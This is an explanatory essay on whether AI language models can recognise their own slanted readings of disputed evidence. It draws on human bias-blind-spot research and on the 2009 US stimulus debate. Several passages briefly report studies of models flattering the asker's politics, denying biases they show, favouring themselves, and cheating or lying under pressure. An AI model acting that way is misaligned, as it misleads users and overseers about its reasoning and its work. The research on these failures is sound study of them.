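# Whether AI systems can recognise their own slanted readings of contested questions

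## Slanted readings and what it takes to recognise one's own

People increasingly use large language models, which are AI systems that generate text, to summarise and weigh evidence, including evidence that experts dispute. Economists, for example, disagree about how much higher unemployment would have been in 2010 without the stimulus package that the United States Congress passed in February 2009. Any answer is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. Nobody can observe a 2010 without the stimulus, so the answer depends on how much one trusts each of several kinds of indirect evidence.

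A model that answers many contested questions may slant its answers the same way each time, and its users may be unable to notice. Outside tests can expose the slant, but only where someone has run them. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that behavioural tests cover a small fraction of the situations a model will meet, which tempts developers to rely on the model's own account of how it would behave. Researchers can check whether that account deserves trust once they have defined what counts as a slant and as recognising one.

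### Slant, error and opinion

A *slant* is a systematic tendency to read evidence as favouring one side more than it does. In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly similarly treats objectionable bias in general as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness.

An example from basketball shows why "systematic" matters. Kelly imagines an incompetent referee who, when two players collide, blames the attacker or the defender at random, whichever teams they play for. The calls are bad, but over a season the mistakes roughly cancel out. A referee who gives the close calls to the home team may make no more mistakes, but they all help the same side. We can't tell the two referees apart from a single call, just as we can't establish from a single answer that a model has a slant.

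A review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the more awkward case of a referee who always blames the attacker, whichever team has the ball. Because these mistakes follow a pattern, the referee seems to count as biased on Kelly's account, which the reviewer thinks is plainly wrong. Whether or not "bias" is the right word, this referee has no slant, because neither team gains. Likewise, a model that regularly misreads statistical tables in ways that hurt both sides equally is unreliable but not slanted.

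The reviewer also argues that a fair reading of misleading evidence can lead to a false belief. People who once believed that the sun circles the earth, for example, were following the evidence they had. A model can likewise be wrong about the 2009 stimulus without reading the evidence unfairly, if the best available studies are wrong.

A model can hold an opinion without being slanted. If it concludes that the stimulus saved jobs, it may be following the evidence. Refusing to take sides doesn't prove that a model is fair, because splitting the difference favours the weaker case when the evidence is strongly on one side. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) allows for this by defining bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that fits the context. It adds that many asymmetries are harmless or even necessary, since an accurate account of the world has to reflect the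 asymmetries in it. For slant, the relevant symmetry is in how a model handles evidence. It should scrutinise two studies of equal quality equally hard, whatever their results.

Slant is hardest to distinguish from a justified prior belief, meaning one held on good grounds before looking at the new evidence. Every learner needs prior assumptions, because many generalisations fit any given set of observations and the observations alone can never determine which to choose. Waters and Honenberger trace this argument to a 1980 paper by Mitchell. An economist who has read fifty sound studies finding small effects, and therefore doubts a fifty-first that finds a huge one, is reasoning well. The economist's reading is slanted if the doubt goes further than the fifty studies support, or if the economist would have readily accepted an equally surprising result in the other direction.

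Resnik (2025), in *LLMs Are Biased Because They Are LLMs*, uses "bias" in a value-free sense to mean the predisposition itself, and offers a first-pass measure of it. The measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of the distance between two probability distributions, to compare the probabilities of a system's possible choices before and after it takes in new information. The smaller the distance, the greater the bias, and if the information changes nothing, the bias is infinite. Infinite bias would be indefensible in a system weighing evidence, but a short distance can be justified, because a well-founded belief should move little when the new evidence is weak. A strong prior and a slant can therefore produce the same final answer, and separating them takes statistical methods that come later.

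### Why disagreement does not show who is slanted

A *contested question* is one on which informed people with the same evidence still disagree. The philosopher Pasnau (2020) describes people who watch the same video and hear the same testimony but reach opposite conclusions about who was at fault.

Suppose two economists have read the same papers on the stimulus and disagree about its effect. One or both may have a slant, or neither may, if they started from different but defensible beliefs about how economies work. Their disagreement alone doesn't show which of these is true, and a contested question has no agreed answer to check them against.

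Asking the two economists does not help much. Kelly observes that an accusation of bias tends to draw a countercharge ("you only think that I'm biased because you're biased!") and that people who share our views look less biased to us than people who do not. Opinions about who is biased on a topic therefore depend partly on opinions about the topic. Kelly does think that a person who is in fact unbiased is generally better placed to stand firm. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that this shows only that the unbiased person is more reliable, and gives that person no better reason, from their own perspective, to think so. The reply also applies to a language model checking its own reading of the stimulus literature, because a model that gives too much weight to one side's studies will tend to do so again during the check.

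The *bias blind spot* is the tendency to see less bias in oneself than in others. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a suspected error in how people judge their own thinking. One proposed cause is that people look for their own bias by introspection. Kelly argued in the talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias* that introspection is necessarily unreliable for this.

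### How a language model acquires its tendencies

Developers build a language model in stages. In *pre-training*, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of each text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. The result is a *base model*, which continues any text plausibly. In *post-training*, developers train the base model further towards behaviour they prefer. They usually begin by training it to imitate example conversations (*supervised fine-tuning*). They may then train it on pairs of answers, one marked as better, and reward it for correct solutions to problems with checkable answers.

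Political and national leanings can enter at either stage. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training text of three openly documented models (OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B). Most documents had no political leaning, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.66 to 6.29. In validation, the software that sorted the documents missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones, so it is unlikely to have created the imbalance. The study also tested the models on 239 policy statements, in many wordings. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions correlated with those in the training text at 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and most base models already showed this pattern. Eight issues is a small sample, and the correlation does not prove that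 the training text caused the models' positions.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, came to a different view by comparing seven small open base models with their post-trained versions. They described incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a stray military aircraft, and asked each model which country had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B was close to neutral about China as a base model but favoured it at odds of roughly 18 to 1 after post-training. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their maker's country or region, though most shifted far less than Qwen. Bladon and Bent concede that the base models may have had preferences that the multiple-choice format did not reveal.

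The two results can both be right, because they concern different models, subjects and ways of asking. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) supports a mixed account. It found that pre-training established much of the deeper bias and that each later stage added more of the shallower kind. The overall proportion of bias rose from 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 51.5% at the end of post-training. All of these studies measure leanings, which may not be slants in the sense defined above. Ceron and colleagues use the word "stances" for a similar reason.

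After training, a user steers the model with a *prompt*, the text that the user or an application supplies. The prompt goes into the *context window*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines this on its documentation page *Context windows* as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. It compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. Many current models also write out reasoning before the answer, called a *chain of thought*, which goes into the same window.

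This arrangement limits the evidence a model can use when someone asks about its slant. It cannot see its past answers to other users unless someone puts them in the context window. Its tendencies are in its weights, but ordinary training does not produce a list of them. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that nothing in pre-training or preference training rewards a model for keeping track of its own behaviour, whereas the training text contains plenty of writing about how AI assistants behave in general.

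The prompt can also change a model's leaning. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports the answers of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, to political questionnaires. With a plain prompt, all six leaned left. Their answers moved right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican, and left when the person appeared to be a progressive Democrat. Claims about a model's slant therefore need to specify the conditions under which it appears. A model's description of itself may also shift towards the asker's apparent views.

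### Three levels of recognition

"Recognising one's own slant" can mean three things of very different difficulty.

A general admission, such as "I may be biased", is nearly worthless as evidence of a model's slant. A statement is evidence about a model's slant only if the model would be less likely to make it with a different slant. A model that has learned to attach this sentence to political answers will produce it whether its slant is large, small or absent, so a reader learns nothing about the slant's size. The sentence also doesn't indicate the slant's direction, so the reader can't tell which way to correct for it. At most, it reminds the reader that language models in general can be biased.

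A model's blanket denial of bias is also a poor guide to its behaviour. According to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT said it had no political views or preferences when asked directly, although earlier studies had repeatedly measured a left lean in its answers. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often Llama-3.3-70B gave up correct exam answers in each subject when a user pushed back, and asked it to predict those rates. It predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions could not show where the problem was worse. Instructions to be fair are also unreliable evidence of how a model will behave. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that telling models to be "neutral and unbiased" never strongly reduced their tendency to favour themselves, and usually did not reduce it at all.

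**A directional self-description** names the questions on which a model's readings are slanted, the direction of the slant and its approximate size. For example, a model might state that its estimates of the *fiscal multiplier*, the change in national output per dollar of government spending or tax cuts, run about 0.2 higher than the evidence supports. This claim would be wrong if the estimates ran low, if the gap were 0.6 or if there were no gap, so a correct claim would be some evidence that the model can recognise its own slant. However, published research often reports that language models lean left, and a model that has absorbed this research can repeat the finding about itself and be right without any knowledge of its own case.

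**Noticing slant in a particular answer** means finding where its reading of the evidence went wrong. For example, the answer might dismiss a study for its small sample and then rely on an equally small study from the other side. This ability is separate from directional self-description. A model could know that its multiplier estimates usually run high and still miss the unequal treatment of two studies in the answer it has just written. It could also find that fault without knowing its general habits, because it can inspect an answer in its context window like any other text. A model that flags every answer as slanted is making only a general admission, because it hasn't identified what went wrong in any particular answer.

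### The three quantities a test must compare

*Measured slant* is the size and direction of a model's slant as researchers estimate it from the model's answers. *Self-report* is the model's own description of its slant when asked. Comparing the two shows whether the self-report is accurate, but not why. If nearly every model overstates the multiplier by about 0.2, a self-report of "0.2 too high" will be accurate, but so would anyone's guess of the same figure for almost any model.

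A model's report of its own slant can be compared with an *outside observer's report*, in which a person or another model estimates the same slant from information available to outsiders. If the observer's estimate is as accurate as the model's, the self-report provides no evidence of *privileged access*, meaning information that a system has about itself and that an outsider with the same inputs and outputs lacks. For the comparison to be fair, both must work from the same material.

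Blandfort and Pawar ran a comparison of this kind in 2026 on twelve model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the models were given only a description of a situation, their predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of 0.04 with what they actually did. The correlation was 0.19 when they could read a record of their own measured behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, reached 0.28 from the same records. The behaviours included caving to pushback, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure, but not the reading of disputed evidence, so the figures may not apply to slant.

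## How people judge bias in themselves and in others

Psychologists asked people about their own biases long before anyone asked language models about theirs. Their experiments show where such self-reports tend to go wrong and how easily a test can fail to measure what it was designed to.

### Surveys of students and travellers

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford University students a booklet describing eight well-documented biases. These included the self-serving tendency to take credit for success but blame circumstances for failure, and biased reading of new information, which is the closest of the eight to slant. The booklet used the words "effect" or "tendency" instead of "bias". The students rated how much they and the average American showed each tendency, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("strongly"). They rated themselves lower than the average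 American on all eight, with an average of 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

The Stanford students may have rated themselves less biased than the average American because they thought, perhaps correctly, that they reasoned better. The researchers therefore asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their average classmate. These students rated themselves 5.05 and their average classmate 5.85, so the gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80. It was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases individually. Another 76 people, waiting for flights at San Francisco's airport, also said they were less biased than the average traveller there that day.

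The classmate survey also covered three shortcomings that people can hardly miss in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking and the *planning fallacy*, the habit of underestimating how long a job will take. The students rated themselves slightly more prone to these than their classmates (5.68 against 5.05), though the difference could be due to chance. The travellers didn't rate themselves as less prone than others either. If people had a general wish to look good, they should have rated themselves as less prone to these shortcomings too. Pronin and colleagues concluded that the biases people underestimate in themselves are mainly those they cannot notice happening.

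Vanity may still be part of the reason. Six psychology students rated 16 biases on how aware people eventually become of each one and how badly it reflects on them. The travellers claimed to be less susceptible than others to the hard-to-notice biases (by 0.53 points) but not to the easy-to-notice ones (0.04). They also claimed to be less susceptible to the unflattering biases (0.61) but not to the more acceptable ones (−0.05). Most of the hard-to-notice biases were also unflattering, so the researchers could not separate the two effects.

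### People who had just shown a bias

Because people can easily deny a bias described in the abstract, Pronin and colleagues asked them about one that many had just shown. When 91 Stanford students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and predicted how the most accurate measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) expected results less flattering than their own ratings, while 63% expected the results to match and 13% thought they had been too modest.

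Some of the students who stood by their ratings were presumably right. Pronin and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that half of the group, 46 students, were better than average. Since 60 students refused to lower their ratings, at least 14 of them must have been wrong. The calculation doesn't show which students were wrong, and it works only if the participants were typical Stanford students.

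Another of their experiments is closer to a test of slant, because it looked at how people judged a piece of evidence. Twenty pairs of students took a bogus test of "social intelligence", in which they matched 18 photographs with written self-descriptions. The experimenter told one member of each pair that they had scored 14 out of 18, and the other that they had scored 6. Both then rated the test's validity from 1 to 7. In 15 of the pairs, the high scorer rated the test as more valid; in those pairs, high scorers gave it an average of 4.53 and low scorers 2.13. The experimenter had assigned the scores at random, so the high scorers had no better grounds for trusting the test.

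The students then read a description of this "self-protective" tendency and judged how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. In the 15 pairs, they rated the influence at 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves. When the question named the tendency without describing it, the difference (4.07 for their partner and 3.67 for themselves) was small enough to be due to chance.

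Most of this gap came from high scorers judging low scorers. High scorers rated their partners' bias at 5.00 and their own at 3.67, whereas low scorers gave ratings of 3.60 and 3.40. The high scorers may have been partly right, because the low scorers' opinions of the test were more extreme. No pair had matching scores, so the experiment can't show whether people excuse only themselves or anyone who agrees with them.

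### Looking inward for bias

People can overlook a bias in themselves even when they have just read about it. Pronin (2009), in *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology*, attributes this to the *introspection illusion*. People judge whether they are biased by searching their own thoughts and motives, and they trust the result. Because most biases operate automatically, the search finds nothing, and people take this as proof that they were fair.

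Pronin illustrates the problem with an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977. Students watched one of two interviews with a university instructor who had an unfamiliar foreign accent. He gave warm answers in one and cold answers in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his accent more pleasant but did not realise that his manner had affected their opinion of it. They confidently claimed the reverse, that his accent had affected how much they liked him. The experimenters knew this was wrong because they had varied his manner and not his accent.

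Wilson and Dunn's review *Self-Knowledge* (2004) extends the point to perception, personality, attitudes and self-esteem. They argue that when people fail to know themselves, it is more often because much of the mind is inaccessible than because they push unwelcome thoughts away.

A reader commenting on Yvain's essay *The limits of introspection* objected that summaries of such experiments often omit how many participants noticed the influence, and whether those people alone could account for the difference between the groups. If they could, introspection would have worked for the very people the experimenters had influenced. The objection has less force against the accent experiment, where the students got the direction of the influence wrong.

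People trust their own introspection more than other people's. In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Pronin and Kugler asked participants to judge how susceptible either they or other people were to several biases, and to report how they had decided. Participants judging themselves relied more on trying to "get inside" their own heads, while those judging others relied more on how people generally behave. Participants also believed that introspection *should* count for more when they assessed themselves.

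In *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005) used this account to predict that people would admit to bias in general more readily than in a particular case, because they can search their memory of a judgement they have just made but can't search their judgement in general.

To test this, they studied 99 Cornell University students. Some predicted how likely they were, compared with other Cornell students, to experience six events, such as getting an attractive job offer before graduation or living past 80. These students then judged how far wishful thinking had affected their predictions. Others judged a fellow student's predictions, or the predictions that they or the average student might make. As expected, students saw the least bias in predictions they had just made themselves.

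The students also ignored evidence of bias in themselves that they used when judging others. They saw more bias in another student's predictions the further these strayed from what people expected a typical student to say (a correlation of 0.45), but for their own predictions the correlation was −0.01. A second experiment, in which 127 students considered ratings of traits such as intelligence and likability, found a similar difference (0.39 for others and 0.09 for themselves).

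In that second experiment, students judging themselves reported using introspection more than students judging others did (5.38 against 4.39 on a nine-point scale), and general theories about how people behave less (4.60 against 5.74). These reports are themselves introspective, so it is awkward to use them to support a theory that introspection is unreliable. The correlations avoid this problem because Ehrlinger and colleagues calculated them from the students' judgements rather than from their accounts of how they had judged.

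The results also suggest that people find it easier to admit that they may be biased in general than to recognise bias in a particular judgement. A test that measures only the general admission could overstate people's self-awareness.

### Why opponents look biased

The introspection illusion explains why people miss their own biases, but it explains less well why they find so many in people who disagree with them. Pronin, in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (2007), adds another cause, *naive realism*, the conviction that one's own perceptions directly reflect reality. People with this conviction expect any informed and open-minded person to see what they see. When someone doesn't, bias is a convenient explanation. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (2004), trace the blind spot partly to the fact that other people's judgements sometimes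 differ from one's own.

Opinion about the disputed 2000 US presidential election fits this pattern. Ehrlinger and colleagues cite Gallup polling in which 94% of George W. Bush's supporters, but only 17% of Al Gore's, thought the Supreme Court's ruling on the Florida recount was fair. Two-thirds of Gore's supporters thought the justices' personal political views had influenced the ruling, compared with 31% of Bush's. The figures don't show which group judged the Court correctly.

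Ehrlinger and colleagues then studied people with a personal stake in a dispute. At campus events about the Middle East in late 2000, they asked 68 Jewish, Arab and Muslim students whether a personal connection to the conflict was more likely to illuminate a person's views or to bias them. Some students answered about their own views, and the rest about the views of someone on the other side. The students thought a personal connection was more biasing for their opponents than for themselves. Arab and Muslim students rated their own connection as more illuminating than biasing, while Jewish students rated theirs near the middle of the scale.

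In a follow-up, researchers asked people about members of their own group instead of themselves. Cornell's varsity athletes had a weight room that intramural athletes were not allowed to use, and the researchers asked both groups to imagine a student committee reconsidering the rule. Participants marked a 16-centimetre line to show whether a committee member's athletic status would help or hinder clear thinking, with positive numbers for help. Varsity athletes gave a fellow varsity athlete 2.41 and an intramural athlete −4.22. Intramural athletes gave a fellow intramural athlete 0.90 and a varsity athlete −2.14. The researchers found a similar pattern when white and ethnic minority students considered affirmative action in admissions.

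People cannot examine a teammate's thoughts as they do their own, so introspection cannot fully explain these results. Ehrlinger and colleagues suggest that people use their own experience as a stand-in for that of someone on the same side. Loyalty to that person would also fit the results. Under either explanation, an outside judge can still be biased, which matters when researchers use one language model to assess the slant of another.

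### A scale for measuring the blind spot

*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) turned the survey method into a standard questionnaire, which researchers have since given to language models. Each of its 14 items describes a bias, such as *confirmation bias*, defined here as the tendency to respond to contrary evidence by strengthening one's belief. Respondents rate how much they and the average American show each bias, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The score is the rating for the average American minus the respondent's self-rating, averaged over the 14 items. Scores can range from −6 to 6, and a positive score means that the respondent claims to be less biased than the average American.

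The questionnaire gives consistent results. Its *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of how well the items agree with one another that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.86 among 172 online workers. When 83 of them took it again eight days later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.80. Another 661 people averaged 1.48. About 85% of them scored far enough above zero to pass a lenient statistical test, and only one person scored clearly below zero.

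Vanity alone does not explain the high scores, which had almost no correlation with narcissism (0.04) and only a weak one with self-esteem (0.15). In another sample, of 156 people, high scorers rated themselves especially well at easy tasks, such as using a computer mouse, and especially badly at hard ones, such as juggling. Someone flattering themselves would have claimed to be good at both. Scopelliti and colleagues infer that high scorers concentrate on their own abilities and forget that most people can use a mouse and few can juggle.

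Scores also predicted how people treat advice. The researchers asked 178 people to estimate the weights of 30 household objects, showed them somebody else's estimate of each one, and let them revise their own. They measured the influence of the advice as

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 10 kilograms, sees an estimate of 20 and moves to 12 has a weight on advice of 0.2. The weight was 0.223 for people one standard deviation below the average blind spot score and 0.164 for people one standard deviation above it. The difference is reliable but small, and both groups stayed close to their first guesses.

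The training experiment is harder to interpret. It concerned the *fundamental attribution error*, which means explaining people's behaviour by their personalities when their situation explains it better. Some of the 297 participants read a short passage about this error and how to correct it, while the rest read about something else. All then answered nine questions designed to reveal it. Training reduced the errors of people with blind spot scores below 2.55, but had no significant effect on people with higher scores. Scopelliti and colleagues suggest that a large blind spot may make bias harder to reduce.

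On this one bias, the people who claimed to be less biased than others may have been partly right. The study's published regression coefficients imply that, among people without the training, each extra point on the blind-spot score went with about 14% fewer errors. Among trained people, the score made no difference. High scorers may have gained little from training because they had less to correct.

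### When a low self-rating is correct

The scale's main weakness is that it does not measure actual bias. Rating oneself as less biased than average is a mistake only for someone who is not less biased. Suppose researchers could measure actual bias on the same seven-point scale, and Ana, Ben and Carla had levels of 3, 5 and 7, making the true average 5. All three rate themselves 4 and the average person 5.

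| Person | Actual bias | Self-rating | Rating of average person | Blind spot score | Correct score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Carla | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 | −2 | +3 |

The three have identical scores, yet Ana is too modest and Carla is badly mistaken. The scores are more informative about the group. When people compare themselves with their own group, the correct scores must average zero, so an average score of 1 means an average error of 1. But online workers who compare themselves with "the average American" are using a different group, and they might really be less biased than average. The error may also lie in how people rate others, since Ehrlinger and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes predict more bias in others than those others later show.

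Scopelliti and colleagues gave 100 people a set of decision-making tests. Blind spot scores were not significantly related to performance on any of them, which counts against the idea that high scorers are generally better at avoiding bias. But this check was indirect, because the tests covered different skills from the 14 items. A direct check compares what people claim about a particular bias with how strongly they show it.

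In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich compared how people judge bias in themselves and in others, using classic errors of reasoning such as *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. According to a summary by Mandel and colleagues, people rated themselves as less susceptible than others to every bias in the study, and the gap was larger among those who did better on several measures of cognitive ability and thinking style. However, the size of the gap was generally unrelated to performance on tasks that tested for these biases, so people who saw a larger gap were generally no less biased.

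West and colleagues found that higher cognitive ability does not reduce the blind spot. Popular accounts have turned this into a claim that clever people are more biased, but the LessWrong post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* notes that, by West and colleagues' own account, most biases are weaker in people of higher cognitive ability. The link between higher ability and a larger blind spot is also uncertain. Scopelliti and colleagues found no significant relation between the blind spot and verbal scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, and a slight negative one with mathematics scores (−0.13).

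### A second look at the causes

In their 2022 study, Mandel and colleagues replaced self-reported test scores with a short test of cognitive ability. Higher ability correlated with a larger blind spot in both experiments, with a coefficient of 0.20 in each. But in the experiment with 653 people, participants with higher ability rated themselves as less biased, while in the experiment with 404 people they rated others as more biased. The blind spot score hides this difference because it combines the two ratings. Mandel and colleagues recommend analysing the ratings separately.

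The experiment with 404 people also tested participants for six biases. For each bias, the researchers wrote two versions of a task and gave each participant one. In the task for *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, the average estimates in the two versions were about 190 and 845. If people with large blind spots really were less biased, their answers should have differed less between versions. This happened only for the halo effect, the tendency to judge attractive people too favourably. For the other five biases, people's performance gave no detectable support to their claims to be less biased than average.

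The same experiment gave the introspection illusion only weak support. Participants reported relying more on general behaviour than on introspection even when they judged themselves (4.67 against 4.38 on a seven-point scale). The difference was larger when they judged others (4.80 against 4.35), as the theory predicts, but the experiment did not reproduce Pronin and Kugler's full reversal. Participants' relative reliance on introspection explained only about 1% of the variation in their blind spot scores.

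Mandel and colleagues prefer an explanation based on survey wording. A typical survey tells participants that people show a certain tendency, then asks how strongly the average person shows it. A high rating may just repeat what the researchers said. But the description doesn't tell participants how biased they themselves are. If this explanation is right, more people should rate others above the middle of the scale than rate themselves there, and self-ratings should vary more from person to person. Both predictions held. In the larger experiment, 74.4% of participants rated others above the middle, and 49.6% rated themselves there.

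Neither result is strong evidence for the wording explanation. The greater share of high ratings for others is mostly the same gap that needs explaining. Self-ratings should vary more even if the wording explanation is wrong, because each participant rates a different person, while ratings of others all describe the same average respondent. An experiment that varied the wording would be a better test.

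The 2002 surveys provide mixed evidence that wording explains why students rated others as more biased than themselves. After the first survey, Pronin and colleagues changed "people" to "some people" in their descriptions, which put less pressure on students to rate others as highly biased. The gap then narrowed, but the comparison group had changed at the same time. Students in the first survey also rated a parent about as unbiased as themselves, which fits the idea that the descriptions mainly affect ratings of people in general. But the wording explanation does not easily account for procrastination, which was in the same questionnaire as the biases and produced no gap.

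The gap is well established. Mandel and colleagues note that another team replicated the 2002 results in preregistered experiments, committing to its plans in advance. It is less certain how much of the gap reflects a failure of self-knowledge.

### What narrows the gap

Explaining to people why introspection fails may work better than describing a bias to them, which was not enough to stop the students from defending their flattering self-ratings. According to Knowt's *The Introspection Illusion*, a set of study notes, Pronin and Kugler gave students an article on unconscious influences called "Unaware of Our Unawareness", and those who read it showed no blind spot. The notes give no sample size, so the result deserves some caution. It suggests that people can discount their failure to find bias in their own thoughts once they understand why introspection would miss it.

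Feedback on one's own performance also seems to reduce the bias blind spot. Scopelliti and colleagues report that a related research programme reduced it by as much as 39%. Participants went through scenarios that could reveal their blind spot, then received critical feedback and training. In Scopelliti and colleagues' own data, better-educated people had lower blind spot scores, though this does not prove that education lowered them.

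The gap can narrow without people knowing themselves better. If training persuaded Ana, Ben and Carla to rate themselves as exactly average, all three would score zero. Carla's error would shrink from 3 points to 2 and Ben would be right, but Ana, the least biased of them, would be less accurate than before.

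## Choosing the questions: disputed macroeconomic counterfactuals

The blind spot scores of Ana, Ben and Carla meant little without a measure of how biased each of them was. Researchers checking a language model's account of its own slant also need to measure that slant, so they first need questions on which a slant would change the answers. Questions with well-known answers are often unsuitable because a model can recall the answer whatever its leanings, although models do err more often in one direction on some economic questions with published answers.

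Macroeconomics, the study of whole economies, has many questions whose answers nobody can look up. Economists can't rerun 2009 with a different federal budget, the way medical researchers can give one group of patients a drug and another a placebo. They can't average over many similar cases either, because deep recessions are rare and each has its own causes. Instead, they use models to estimate what would have happened, and every model needs assumptions, such as how much of a temporary tax cut people will spend.

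Asatryan, Havlik and colleagues (2020) point out in *Biases in fiscal multiplier estimates* that a large fiscal multiplier supports extra government spending, while a small or negative one supports austerity. They add that economists can choose among many methods, models and datasets to estimate it. A researcher with a preferred conclusion therefore has many chances to reach it, deliberately or not.

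### The 2009 stimulus

In January 2009, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, two economists on President-elect Barack Obama's team, predicted that a stimulus package would create three to four million jobs by the end of 2010. Romer and Bernstein warned that unemployment would otherwise reach 9% by then, according to *Will the stimulus bill crowd out good economics?*, a critical brief by de Rugy and Jones from the free-market Mercatus Center. In February, Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a mixture of spending and tax cuts. The Council of Economic Advisers, the White House office that Romer by then led, put the act's total fiscal impact at $787 billion in *Estimates of Job Creation from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act*.

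Unemployment soon passed the level that Romer and Bernstein had feared, and by December 2009 it was 10%, even with the act in force. House Republicans responded with *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday* (2010), which presented the figure as evidence that the act had failed to deliver the promised jobs.

The figure doesn't show that. The forecast depended on two guesses, one about how bad the slump would be and one about how much the act would help. Afterwards, economists could observe only the combined result:

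observed unemployment = unemployment without the act − reduction due to the act

An observed unemployment rate of 10% is equally consistent with the act having done nothing and with it having lowered the rate by two points, from the 12% it would otherwise have reached. Defenders of the act say that Romer and Bernstein underestimated the slump, and later revisions to the statistics did show that the economy had been shrinking faster in late 2008 than first reported. That makes a deeper slump plausible, but it doesn't show how much the act helped. Before the act passed, the Joint Economic Committee complained in *Romer and Bernstein Analysis of Stimulus Effects* (2009) that the forecast gave no useful standard for judging the results.

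Counting jobs directly doesn't solve the problem. The act required most organisations that received grants, loans or contracts to report the jobs they had created or kept with the money, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act on Employment*. That count includes builders who would have found work on private projects anyway, and leaves out waiters whose restaurants survived because builders ate there.

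The Council of Economic Advisers estimated the act's total effect on jobs with the method that Romer and Bernstein had used for their forecast. Such an estimate cannot show whether their multipliers were right, because it takes them as given.

### The same output, two histories

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the multiplier. Economists who know what the economy produced can estimate what it would have produced without a stimulus:

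output without stimulus = observed output − (multiplier × stimulus)

Suppose that a country's output was $14,700 billion last year and $15,000 billion this year, that the government spent $300 billion on stimulus this year, and that unemployment is 10%. These figures are illustrative, not actual US data. Suppose also, following a common rule of thumb, that each 1% of output lost adds half a percentage point to unemployment.

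| | Multiplier of 0.5 | Multiplier of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed output | $15,000 billion | $15,000 billion |
| Output due to the stimulus | $150 billion | $450 billion |
| Output without the stimulus | $14,850 billion | $14,550 billion |
| Change from last year without the stimulus | +1% | −1% |
| Unemployment without the stimulus | 10.5% | 11.5% |

An economist who thinks the multiplier is 0.5 concludes that the recovery had begun and the government sped it up, while one who thinks it is 1.5 concludes that the economy would have kept shrinking without government action. They agree on every published statistic, so checking the accounts more carefully would not settle their dispute.

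### The case for a large effect and the case for a small one

Both multipliers are within the range of published estimates. Asatryan and colleagues drew on 1,069 estimates from 104 studies. The average was 0.85, but even without the lowest and highest 5%, the estimates ranged from −0.19 to 2.27. The average multiplier was 1.27 for public investment, 0.97 for general spending, 0.52 for tax cuts and 0.39 for transfers such as benefit payments, so the effect of the 2009 act depends partly on its mix of measures.

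Supporters of a large effect argue that 2009 was an unusually good time for stimulus. Government spending normally competes with private firms for workers and materials, and the central bank may raise interest rates in response. In 2009 many workers were idle and interest rates were already close to zero, so neither effect should have cancelled much of the gain. Economists have also compared states that received more stimulus with states that received less, and often found sizeable gains in employment.

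State comparisons use many cases instead of one, but they measure only how states did relative to each other. If people in every state cut back because they expected higher federal taxes later, the comparison would miss it. It would also miss benefits that spread equally to all states. Economists need a model to estimate the national effect from the differences between states, and that model depends on the same disputed assumptions.

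On the other side, Salmon (2025), in a review for the Mercatus Center, found that multipliers generally lie between 0.50 and 0.90. Estimates were higher when the economy had spare capacity or interest rates were near zero, which supports part of the argument for a large effect. But Salmon found little robust evidence that multipliers exceed 1 even when interest rates are near zero, and estimates were lower for governments with high debts. A small effect is plausible because households may save a temporary tax cut and state governments may use federal money to replace their own.

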